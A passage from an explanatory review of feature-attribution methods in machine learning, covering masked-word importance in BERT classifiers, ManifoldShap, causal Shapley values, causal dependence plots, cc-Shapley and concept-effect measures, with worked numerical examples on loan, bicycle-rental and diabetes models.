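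So these methods measure what a feature adds to the others, not the effect of setting it. The difference also matters in real data. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when Hooker and Mentch retrained the forest after shuffling it, possibly because other columns contained much of the same information.

### Masked and deleted words

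Text has no natural value for a missing word. To measure how much the word "terrible" matters in a film review, an analyst might delete it, set its numerical code to zeros, or replace it with a mask marker (a special symbol for a hidden word). If the training texts contained no such alterations, the new input is out of distribution.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, first reject a common argument against using such inputs, which is that we cannot tell whether a drop in the model's confidence comes from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input. They reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the word changed its output. Making the altered input familiar would require different training data, which would produce a different model.

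Hase and colleagues suggest that when people are told a word was important, they assume this reflects how the model has learned to treat the word as evidence. But if the training data contained nothing like the altered input, the model's output for it depends largely on other things, such as the random numbers from which training started and the designer's choice of settings. The explanation then means something different from what people take it to mean. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

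One example is a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, and trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just the mask marker, so every explanation compares a word's score with the marker's score, which no training example determined. Suppose the model from one training run gives the marker a 90% probability of being positive, and the model from another gives it 10%. If both models give "good" 95%, its importance is 5 percentage points in the first and 85 in the second, even if they give every word the same probability.

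The argument is convincing for that classifier, but it depends on the suggestion about what people expect. The random starting point also affects outputs for ordinary inputs, and a rejected applicant has to accept the output of the model that one particular run produced. An analyst could avoid misleading people by telling them exactly what was done to the text and how the output changed.

Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removing words matters. They used two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). For each task, they trained ten classifiers based on BERT and ten based on its successor, RoBERTa. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and compared five methods of removing those same words. They took higher accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were closer to the model's training data.

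The mask marker and a setting that stops the network from attending to the removed words worked best. Replacing the words' codes with zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate than the marker for BERT on film reviews. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than ten points below the best method. This is surprising because it produces the most natural text. However, a plausible word can also support a different answer. The marker probably worked well partly because BERT and RoBERTa were originally trained on text that contained it, before they were turned into classifiers.

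Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds altered texts to the classifier's training data. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets, but accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference.

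The retraining also changed how well explanations scored. A common test, comprehensiveness, removes the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. The table gives that fall, in percentage points, for explanations found by trying random sets of words and keeping the best.

| Data set | Standard training | Counterfactual Training |
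|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 35.3 | 22.2 |

Hase and colleagues attribute the higher figures for standard training to the strangeness of the altered texts, which makes it easier to find a set of words whose removal makes the classifier's confidence very high or very low. They may be right, but the table does not isolate this cause. The retrained classifiers had been trained to answer from whatever words were left, so removing the important ones would affect them less even if the standard classifiers did not react oddly to the altered texts.

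Their point about different models also applies to the remedy. A retrained classifier, like the Elastic Net, cannot be used to explain decisions its predecessor made, so the remedy helps only developers who retrain before they deploy. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that retraining removes all influence of the random starting point.

### Models trained with missing inputs

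Some newer models are trained from the beginning on texts with missing inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Its training replaces a random share of the words and word fragments in a text with a mask marker, and the model has to restore them. A word's importance is measured by replacing it with the marker and taking the difference between the logits before and after. This is the logit change from the previous section, applied to a single input.

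Madsen and colleagues call such a score causally faithful only if it meets three conditions. It must be about variables that the model computes with, training must have covered the altered inputs (a condition they call validity), and the score must predict what an intervention will do. Training with masks ensures validity, but it does not by itself show that the scores correctly predict the effects of interventions.

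Even a mask marker that the model saw in training may not be neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added 50 extra markers to the input of language models trained on masked text. Predictions of the hidden answer were markedly more sensitive to those markers than to the ordinary words, although for one family of models this sensitivity was not reflected in performance. If the marker itself influences the prediction, replacing a word with it measures the combined effect of removing the word and adding the marker.

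The older problem remains for models without such training. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that a model trained only to predict the next item in a sequence was never trained on mask markers, so its predictions for masked inputs are extrapolations with no guarantee. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes missingness bias, a distortion in which models misclassify altered inputs even though the relevant features are still there. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims that replacing a word with a mask marker introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts, but this can be true only if the model's training included the marker.

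Training with missing inputs also changes what the scores mean. When an entry is missing, the best prediction is the conditional expectation given the other entries. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses this kind of training to get conditional probabilities. For each training example, it draws a number u between 0 and 1 and hides each candidate feature with probability u. For data in tables, the network also receives a list of which features are present, so it can distinguish a hidden value from a real zero.

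Suppose the bank retrains its loan model in this way, and the old model's probabilities of repayment were exactly right. With both entries filled in, the scores stay the same. With a high income and a blank postcode, the best estimate is 0.9·73.1% + 0.1·26.9% = 68.5%, a logit of 0.78. With both entries blank it is 50%, a logit of 0. For an applicant with a high income in postcode group 1, income therefore gets a Shapley value of ½·0.78 + ½·0 = 0.39, almost the same as its observational value of 0.4. (The small difference arises because the new model averages probabilities rather than logits.)

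Blanking an entry is a real intervention on the retrained model, and the resulting score is correct for that model. But correlation determines the size of the score, as it does under the observational reading. If we keep the postcode and replace the income with a different one, the logit still does not change.

### Restricting interventions to realistic inputs

A different remedy leaves the model alone and restricts the inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a value function called ManifoldShap:

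$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z]$$

Here Z is the region of realistic inputs. To estimate v(S), an analyst sets the features in S, draws the others from the data as usual, discards every combination that falls outside Z, and averages the model's outputs over the rest. Z could be the region where the data density exceeds some threshold, or it could be defined by a second model trained to separate real cases from artificial ones. Z must contain the case to explain, and some of the combinations must fall inside it, or there would be nothing to average.

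Restricting inputs to Z keeps a model's behavior outside Z from affecting the scores. If two models differ by at most some amount everywhere in Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most that amount. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the scores no longer depend on c when Z contains only cases where X3 is the product of X1 and X2.

One test used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned x1 and ignored x2. The marginal score never ranked x2 above x1, but the conditional score did so in more than 30% of 500 cases, and ManifoldShap did so in 4%. The researchers then altered the model outside a region that held 99.9% of the data, which left its measured test error at 0. After this change, the marginal score ranked x2 first in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10%.

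They also used two data sets on crime, with models that relied only on race for realistic inputs. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most cases. The marginal and conditional scores ranked columns that the models ignored on those inputs first more often than ManifoldShap did. Like Janzing and colleagues, they used marginal scores as the standard of correctness, in this case those of the unaltered model, so the tests show only how well ManifoldShap approximates those scores.

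The approximation fails for features that are always equal. Suppose the model is again f = x1, and both features are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. Let Z contain only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). To find v(x2) for the case (1, 1), we set x2 to 1 and draw x1 from the data, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 1) equally often. We discard (0, 1) because it is outside Z. Only (1, 1) remains, so the average output is 1.

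| | Marginal | Conditional | ManifoldShap with equal pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(x1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(x2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| v(x1, x2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The restricted score exactly equals the conditional score, because discarding the mismatched pairs restores the link between the features that the intervention was supposed to break. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* reports that the two scores also behaved alike in an experiment with a correlation of 0.99, and calls this a potential failure mode.

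When features are only partly correlated, a feature's credit can depend heavily on where the analyst draws the boundary of Z, so readers need to know that boundary to interpret the credit. In the loan table, each mismatched pair of postcode and income makes up 5% of applicants. If Z includes those pairs, nothing is discarded and income gets a credit of 0 for the applicant with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1. If Z includes only pairs that make up at least 6% of applicants, the mismatched pairs are discarded and income gets 0.5, which is more than its conditional value of 0.4.

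When two features are always equal, no score can use only realistic inputs, give no credit to features the model ignores, and still have its credits add up to the required total, so a better choice of Z would not help. A model that returns x1 and a model that returns x2 agree on every realistic input, so a score that uses only those inputs must give both models the same credits. If the score also gives no credit to ignored features, x2 must get 0 because the first model ignores it, and x1 must get 0 because the second model does. But the credits for the case (1, 1) have to add up to 1/2.

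Marginal scores can depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, while conditional scores and ManifoldShap can give credit to a feature the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* defends allowing such credit by arguing that a model should be defined mainly by its behavior on the data. That argument will not satisfy an engineer who wants to know whether a program reads a forbidden field, because a nonzero score doesn't show that it does.

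### When strange inputs are the point

An engineer debugging a model may have good reason to test it on strange inputs. A clerk can type an income with an extra zero, a sensor can fail, and new customers can combine features in ways that earlier customers never did. The engineer needs to check behavior that training never constrained, and testing only realistic inputs would hide it.

The reply is sound, but it does not justify every unrealistic input. If the software always computes X3 from X1 and X2, the model will receive mismatched values only if that calculation breaks, and the engineer can test the calculation directly. If a person types in all three numbers, mismatches will happen sooner or later. We cannot tell from the training data alone which inputs a system will receive.

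Even where strange inputs do occur, averaging over shuffled rows is a poor way to look for faults, because it weights each combination by how often shuffling produces it. That frequency may have little to do with how often clerks make the mistake or how much harm would follow. A list of likely errors, with the change in the logit for each, would be more useful. An engineer could also use ManifoldShap, whose definition allows Z to be any region of interest, including the set of inputs that a plausible fault would create.

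Hooker and Mentch's 100 networks suggest a way to check how much a measured effect depends on unconstrained behavior. The engineer can train the same kind of model several times from different random starting points and measure the effect in each copy. A large spread among copies that predict equally well suggests that the data did not determine the effect. A small spread is weaker evidence that the data did determine it, because all the copies may extrapolate in the same way, as linear models do. The engineer should still report the figure for the deployed copy separately, because that copy will receive the clerk's mistakes.

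## Setting an input and changing the world

A clerk who corrects the income on a loan form changes one entry. An applicant who finds a better-paid job changes their actual income, and may then move house or pay off a debt, which changes other entries on the next form. "The effect of income" could mean the effect of either change on a model's prediction, or the effect of income on whether people repay their loans.

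These effects differ in the loan model that ignores income, where overwriting the income entry does not change the logit. A real change in income can affect the logit only by changing where the applicant lives. Suppose postcode and income agree for 90% of applicants only because income affects where applicants live. Then 90% of applicants would live in postcode group 1 if everyone had a high income, and 10% would if everyone had a low income, so the expected logit would differ by 1.6. But if postcode and income agree only because both depend on the wealth of the applicant's parents, changing income would not change where anyone lives, and the difference would be 0.

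| What changes | What we measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The income entry | the model's logit | 0 |
| Real income | the model's logit | 1.6 if income determines postcode, 0 if a common cause explains the link |
| Real income | repayment | unknown, since the model says nothing about it |

Filling in the first row requires only access to the model. The second row also requires knowing how the features affect one another, and the third requires knowing what causes repayment.

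### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define a Shapley value for the kind of effect in the second row. Their value function is

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Janzing and colleagues start from the same expression, but they apply the do operator to the model's inputs, so the other inputs keep their usual distribution. Here, by contrast, the do operator applies to the real features, so setting one changes the distribution of everything it causes. The rest of the calculation is the usual Shapley formula.

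The definition also allows us to split each feature's contribution in two. Take one order of the features, let S be the features that come before feature i, and let R be those that come after it. Then

$$\text{direct} = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S, x_i)] - E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)]$$

The direct effect is the change in the model's expected output when feature i is set to its value and the features later in the order keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the distribution of those later features shifts in response. Averaging each effect over all orders gives a direct and an indirect Shapley value. Marginal Shapley values have only a direct part, because their calculation holds the distribution of the other features fixed.

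### Four graphs and three answers

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the differences between methods with the model f = b·x2, which ignores x1. Both features have an average of 0, and among cases with X1 = x1 the average of X2 is a·x1. At least four causal graphs could produce these data:

- Chain, X1 → X2. The season affects the temperature, and the model uses the temperature to predict bicycle rentals.
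- Fork, X2 → X1. The season again affects the temperature, but the model uses the season to predict hotel bookings.
- Confounder. A hidden cause, such as a genetic predisposition, affects both obesity and sleep apnea, and the model predicts hours of sleep.
- Cycle. Obesity and sleep apnea each make the other worse.

Let b = 1, a = 0.5 and x1 = x2 = 2. The output is 2 and its average is 0, so there are 2 units of credit to divide. In every graph, v is 0 with no features set and 2 whenever x2 is set, so only v(x1) varies between graphs. Setting X1 to 2 raises the expected value of X2 to 1 in the chain and the cycle, and leaves it at 0 in the fork and with the confounder.

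If both orders count equally, x1 gets half of v(x1), because it adds nothing when it comes after x2. The credits are then (0.5, 1.5) when v(x1) is 1 and (0, 2) when v(x1) is 0. An asymmetric Shapley value counts only the orders that put known causes before their effects. In the chain, it gives x1 all of v(x1), so the credits are (1, 1).

| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
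| Marginal | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Conditional | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Causal | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Asymmetric causal | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |

All of x1's credit is indirect, and all of x2's is direct. In general, the three possible answers for the credit given to (x1, x2) are (0, b·x2), (½ab·x1, b·x2 − ½ab·x1) and (ab·x1, b·x2 − ab·x1).

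The first two rows are constant because marginal and conditional scores do not depend on the graph. Conditional scores therefore credit x1 in the fork and confounder cases, even though changing X1 would not change X2 in either. The asymmetric conditional score corrects this for the fork but not for the confounder, where neither feature causes the other and the score therefore still includes both orders.

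All four graphs fit the same data, so the analyst has to choose between them using information from outside the data. Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst only to arrange the features in groups, from causes to effects, and to say whether the features in each group are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. This is less information than a complete graph requires, but a mistake about the source of the correlation is enough to change the credit of x1 from 0 to 0.5.

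They tried this on 2011 and 2012 bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with a model that used the long-term trend, the season and the weather, which they placed in that causal order. The temperature was about 13 °C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores were almost the same for both days and mostly credited temperature. The causal scores also credited the season and differed between the days, because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

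Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation more natural, citing psychological theories that people explain an event by contrasting it with what is normal in its context. That is plausible for these two days, but they did not test the explanations on people, and they say user studies are still needed. The marginal explanation also correctly describes what the model did with its inputs, including a temperature that was nearly the same on both days.

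### Crediting the first cause or the last

Frye and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose the orders for asymmetric Shapley values. The distal approach puts causes first, as in the table, and favors root causes. The proximate approach puts effects first and favors the causes closest to the output. In the chain, the proximate approach gives (0, 2), so the choice of approach determines which feature gets all of the indirect credit.

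A variant of the proximate approach can help test for discrimination. Suppose women and men apply to different university departments, some of which are harder to get into. If the analyst considers the choice of department a fair reason for a difference in admissions, they put department before gender in every order, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. If gender came first, it would also get credit for its influence on the choice of department.

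Asymmetric scores can change abruptly, however. Heskes and colleagues use a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. Suppose the analyst adds an arrow of strength zero from X1 to X2. The data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric method now uses only the order with X1 first, so X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 1/2. The ordinary causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each. Heskes and colleagues therefore recommend asymmetric causal scores only where the causes have a clear order in time.

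### What the rejected applicant can learn

Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal scores follow if one distinguishes real features from the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues do. They choose not to make this distinction, and they object that marginal scores ignore root causes with strong indirect effects, such as a genetic marker that influences a prediction only through other measurements.

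The two sides disagree less than this suggests. If income determines postcode, one graph can hold both positions:

real income → real postcode → postcode entry → output
real income → income entry → output

Janzing and colleagues set the income entered into the model, while Heskes and colleagues set real income. Both calculations can be right, because they concern different variables. Heskes and colleagues prove that the two give the same result when all correlations between features come from common causes. Keeping the two variables separate seems better, because only a graph with both can represent a pay rise as well as a typing error.

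The marginal score correctly identifies the postcode entry as the one that must change for a rejected applicant to get a different decision, but it does not show whether a pay rise would change that entry. A causal score can account for the effect of pay on postcode if the graph is right, but the score is not the size of the pay rise's effect on the output. In the chain example, setting X1 to 2 raises the expected output by 1, which is the figure the applicant needs. The causal Shapley value of x1 is only 0.5, because x2 is already fixed in half of the orders.

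Even that figure is an average over the population. An applicant who owns a house might stay in it after a pay rise, and would then get the same logit as before. Someone who moved to a more expensive postcode to get a loan might be approved but find it harder to repay it.

### Plotting total and direct dependence

An applicant who wants to know the size of an effect could use a causal dependence plot, an extension of the partial dependence plot proposed by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen in *Causal Dependence Plots*. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features. For each case and each value on the horizontal axis, the analyst sets the chosen feature to that value, uses the causal model to work out how the case's other features would respond, and runs the predictive model on the result. Averaging the predictions over all cases gives the total dependence curve. Holding the other features at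 their original values instead gives the direct dependence curve, which is the same as the ordinary partial dependence plot.

Their main example uses parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, in artificial units:

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

The model f = F − P² predicts salary perfectly. If P rises from 0.5 to 1 while F stays fixed, the prediction falls by 0.75. If F responds to the change in P, F rises by 1.75 on average and the prediction rises by 1. Someone who saw only the partial dependence plot would conclude that richer parents lower the predicted salary.

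The predictive model can also be wrong about the world. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from these equations, and its direct dependence plot for P sloped upward, although the true direct effect is negative. A correct causal model of the features does not fix this, because the plot still shows the forest's predictions.

The method can also plot a feature the model does not use, if the causal model links it to the features the model does use. A regulator could use this to examine how a lender's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute that the lender left out of the model.

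### When an effect on the model marks a cause in the world

Under some conditions, changing an input does reveal what would happen to the real outcome. Suppose f(x) is the true average outcome for people with features x. The marginal expectation for a single feature is then

$$\sum_{x_{\text{rest}}} E[Y \mid x_j, x_{\text{rest}}]\,P(x_{\text{rest}})$$

This is the adjustment formula from the drug example, applied to the real outcome. It gives the effect of setting the feature if the other inputs account for all confounding and the feature does not affect any of them. The model must also be accurate for every combination of input values in the sum, including rare ones. If the feature affects the outcome partly through another input, as it does through school funding, the formula leaves out that part of the effect.

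Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask a simpler question, which is whether a nonzero effect on the model means that the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. They take a yes-or-no feature, switch it from 0 to 1 in every case, and average the change in the predicted probability. Their theorem says that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause, under four conditions:

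- the model gives the true probabilities
- there are no unmeasured variables
- no input is an effect of the outcome
- the data are faithful to the causal graph, so that two variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

The theorem is appealing because analysts can use it without knowing how the inputs affect one another. A biologist may know that gene activity affects the production of a protein without knowing which genes regulate which others.

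As stated, though, the theorem does not account for effects that cancel. Suppose switching X1 from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the outcome from 0.4 to 0.8 when X2 = 1 and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 when X2 = 0. If the two values of X2 are equally common, the average effect is 0, although X1 is a direct cause. Faithfulness does not rule this out. If X2 causes X1 and the two agree 90% of the time, no two of the three variables are independent, even given the third. The theorem holds if the test is whether X1 has an effect for at least one input, instead of whether its average effect is nonzero.

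Unmeasured variables weaken the conclusion further. Cheng and colleagues allow a direct cause to be unmeasured if the inputs include one of its causes or effects, which they count as a suitable substitute. This makes sense for checking whether a model relies on the right kind of information, but it doesn't help someone who wants to intervene, because changing an effect of the unmeasured cause may not change the outcome. If an unmeasured direct cause has no such substitute, they rule out a causal interpretation.

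In simulations with 10,000 cases each, the inputs with nonzero effects closely matched the true direct causes when the researchers measured every variable, with scores mostly between 93% and 99%. Scores were between 84% and 99% when some variables were unmeasured but had substitutes, and between 69% and 86% when unmeasured direct causes had none. These scores probably measure only the share of true causes that the method found, so false alarms would not lower them. The printed formula divides the union of the two sets by the number of true causes, which could never give less than 100%, so the researchers presumably meant the overlap.

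A further test used simulated car insurance data in which the causes of a claim's cost were known. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The regression's six largest effects were all for direct causes (damage to the car and theft). The forest's fourth and fifth largest were for the severity of the accident, which affects the cost only through other variables. So a model's accuracy on ordinary cases does not show how well its effects match the causes.

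### Customers who report bugs

The documentation of the SHAP software includes a warning about reading its scores as advice. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription company. They trained a model to predict renewal from eight features and compared its SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew from the simulation. The model had no access to two other variables: how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had encountered.

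| Feature | What the SHAP values suggest | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more renewals | none | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | fewer renewals | slightly more renewals | Customers with less need for the product get larger discounts |
| Advertising | more renewals | none | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades |
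| Sales calls | a small increase | a larger increase | Calls work partly through other interactions, which get some of the credit |
| State of the economy | more renewals | more renewals | No important difference |

The SHAP values describe the model correctly, since entering a higher number of reported bugs raises its prediction. But introducing bugs would not help the company keep its customers. That mistake is easy to notice, but the company might discover the one about advertising only after spending the money.

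The right fix depends on what caused the error. For advertising, the model's inputs include the confounders, so Dillon and colleagues could use double machine learning. This method uses the other features to train one model to predict advertising and another to predict renewal, then tests whether the first model's errors help predict the second's. They found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). For sales calls, they removed the other interactions from the model, which brought the scores closer to the true effect. Neither fix works for discounts, because nobody measured the need for the product. Double machine learning still estimated a large negative effect, and only an experiment or some other source of randomness could have corrected it.

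### Collider bias

Adding more features to a model can also create a misleading association. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Let Y be 1 if the patient has diabetes, which is true of 15% of patients, and let C be the carbohydrates in the breakfast. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

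where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and is independent of diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes that point into it. Once we know its value, its causes become informative about each other. At a reading of 120, the probability of diabetes is about 0.5% after a breakfast with C = 60 and about 74% after one with C = 20, because a large breakfast would explain the reading and a small one would not.

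An observational Shapley value therefore gives a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe call C a suppressor, a feature that helps a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Their alternative, the causal context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley, observes the feature under study and intervenes on the others:

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

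They average this difference over sets S with the usual Shapley weights. Setting glucose by intervention cuts the arrows from breakfast and diabetes into it, so breakfast no longer tells us anything about diabetes. For a patient with G = 120 and C = 20, the credits in percentage points are:

| | Observational Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Breakfast | 35.8 | 0 |
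| Sum | 59.4 | 23.6 |

The probability of diabetes is 59.4 points above average, so in this case cc-Shapley leaves more than half of the difference unattributed. That is acceptable for someone who wants to know whether breakfast is related to diabetes. A doctor interpreting the reading has good reason to prefer the first column, because the size of the breakfast changes what the reading means.

Despite its name, a cc-Shapley value is not the effect of changing a feature. Glucose gets credit although it is an effect of diabetes, not a cause. Martin and Haufe considered intervening on the feature under study as well, but then every feature in this example would get a value of zero.

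They also tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models with eight features and a target, to see how one feature's importance changed when they added a second. If the second was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance greatly, while intervening on it did not. They did not supply the causal graphs for this test, because an algorithm can recover the graph of a linear model from the data when the noise is not normally distributed.

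In measurements of eight proteins, the task was to predict the level of a protein called PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slightly positive association with PKA when considered alone. PKC's observational Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This agrees with the theory, but no experiment in the study shows which sign is useful to a biologist. The method assumes that the graph is known or recoverable and that there are no hidden common causes. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features.

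### Attributing effects on the real outcome

The Causal Attribution Score, or CAS, applies the Shapley value to the third kind of effect, that of real actions on a real outcome. *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) starts with a list of actions, each with a baseline level and a target level. For a person with characteristics x, v(S) is the expected outcome if the actions in S are at their target levels and the rest are at baseline. The Shapley formula divides the actions' joint effect among them, and CAS converts each action's contribution into a share of the total absolute contribution. For example, contributions of +3 and −1 become 75% and 25%, or +75% and −25% in the signed version.

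Contributions of +0.003 and −0.001 would give the same shares, so a person choosing an action also needs the original figures, as Georgiades and Varnava acknowledge. They provide two population scores because there are two ways to average. Suppose only action A affects nine people in ten, with an effect of 1, and only action B affects the tenth, with an effect of 100. A's share averaged across people is 90%, but its share of the total effect is only about 8%.

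They tested the score in eight simulation runs, each with three actions and 2,200 cases. The average error in the individual shares was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when they estimated each action's effect separately. In another set of runs, the advantage was 0.091 when the actions interacted strongly and disappeared when they did not interact, as the definition implies.

The real-data analysis used a related score that divides an estimated treatment effect among people's characteristics. The score describes who benefits more or less from a treatment, not what would happen if their characteristics changed. In an experiment with 5,099 unemployed people in Pennsylvania, some were offered a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th among the predictors of how long people stayed unemployed, but second among the characteristics that explained differences in the bonus's estimated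 effect. The two rankings measure different things, so a difference between them does not show that the second is correct. The estimates were also unstable. For one typical person, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main run, but averaged −0.155 over five repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.120.

All of these scores require well-defined actions. They also require the assumptions behind Khademi and Honavar's method, which are that the data include every common cause and that each treatment occurs among every kind of person. A randomized experiment justifies the comparison for the treatment it randomizes, but not for other features.

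In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) try to avoid specifying a graph for each new data set. They trained a neural network on artificial tables from 11 families of causal models. For each table, they knew how much the outcome would change if somebody set a feature to one standard deviation above its mean instead of one below. The network learned to predict this change, divided by the outcome's standard deviation, for every feature at once. Given a new table, it estimates these changes without a graph or a predictive model to explain.

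The causal assumptions are now in the training data. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the best possible network of this kind would return the average effect over the causal models that fit the table, weighted by how common they were in training. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.6, and the table fits "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well. In a linear model without confounding, the effect of X would be 1.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. If both directions were equally common in training, the network should return 0.6, which is wrong in both cases.

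On new artificial tables, the network's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP values. SHAP values are not designed to estimate these effects, so their lower correlations mainly confirm that the quantities differ. The tables also came from the same kinds of causal model as the training data, which favors the network. The network did worst on linear models with normally distributed noise, where the data often do not determine the direction of causation, and on models with hidden common causes.

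FADO did less well on data from a real marketing experiment, in which a company randomly chose which customers got an e-mail and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that copied the outcome with some noise, and therefore could not affect it. FADO estimated an effect of +1.03 for that column and −0.01 for the e-mail, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.09. The estimate for the e-mail was too low compared with the experiment's result. On 124 other randomized trials without such added columns, FADO's estimates correlated at 0.85 with the trials' results, while those of CausalPFN, a network designed to estimate the effect of one specified treatment, correlated at 0.96. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features and not for estimating the size of effects, but it also ranked the features incorrectly in the marketing experiment.

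## When the feature is a concept

Suppose the bank also asks each applicant for a short letter, and a second model reads the letter and returns a logit. An engineer can overwrite the income entry on a form, but a letter has no entry for politeness. To make the letter more polite, the engineer has to rewrite it, and could do so by adding "please" and "thank you", removing an insult, or turning demands into requests. Each of these edits may change the logit by a different amount.

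Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with body mass index. Exercise, surgery and illness can all lower it by the same amount but affect survival differently, so "the effect of a lower body mass index" is ambiguous until somebody specifies how it was lowered.

Deleting the words that name a concept doesn't remove the concept either. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) point out in *CausaLM* that if one deletes a politician's name from a news article, a classifier could probably still identify the politician, because the choice of politician also affects which adjectives the writer uses and which other people the article mentions.

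### The Causal Concept Effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat a concept as a cause of the image or text that the model receives:

concepts → image → output

The second arrow is the classifier, which anyone with access can run. The first arrow is the process that produces the images, such as the objects in a street, the light and the camera. Intervening on a concept means changing its value in that process and letting the process produce a new image. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the Causal Concept Effect is

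$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = E_g[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - E_g[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

where I is the image and g is the process that produces it. This is an average treatment effect with the concept as the treatment. The subscript g matters, because adding a car by pasting the same picture of a car into every photograph is a different process from photographing streets with more traffic, and the two can give different effects.

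The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails if two concepts exclude each other. Even when the assumption holds, it can be hard to say what counts as keeping the other concepts the same. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier that recognizes doctors, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each male doctor with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way. It would still be unclear whether her hair should be as short as his.

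The version for a single case comes from Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*. If u stands for everything else about the situation that produced the text x, the individual effect of changing C to c′ is

$$\text{ICaCE}(x, c') = E[f(X) \mid do(C=c',\, U=u)] - f(x)$$

In practice, one estimates it by running the model on the original text and on one altered version, then subtracting one output from the other. Any error comes from the altered version, which may not be the text the same situation would have produced if C had been different.

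### TCAV and a correlated concept

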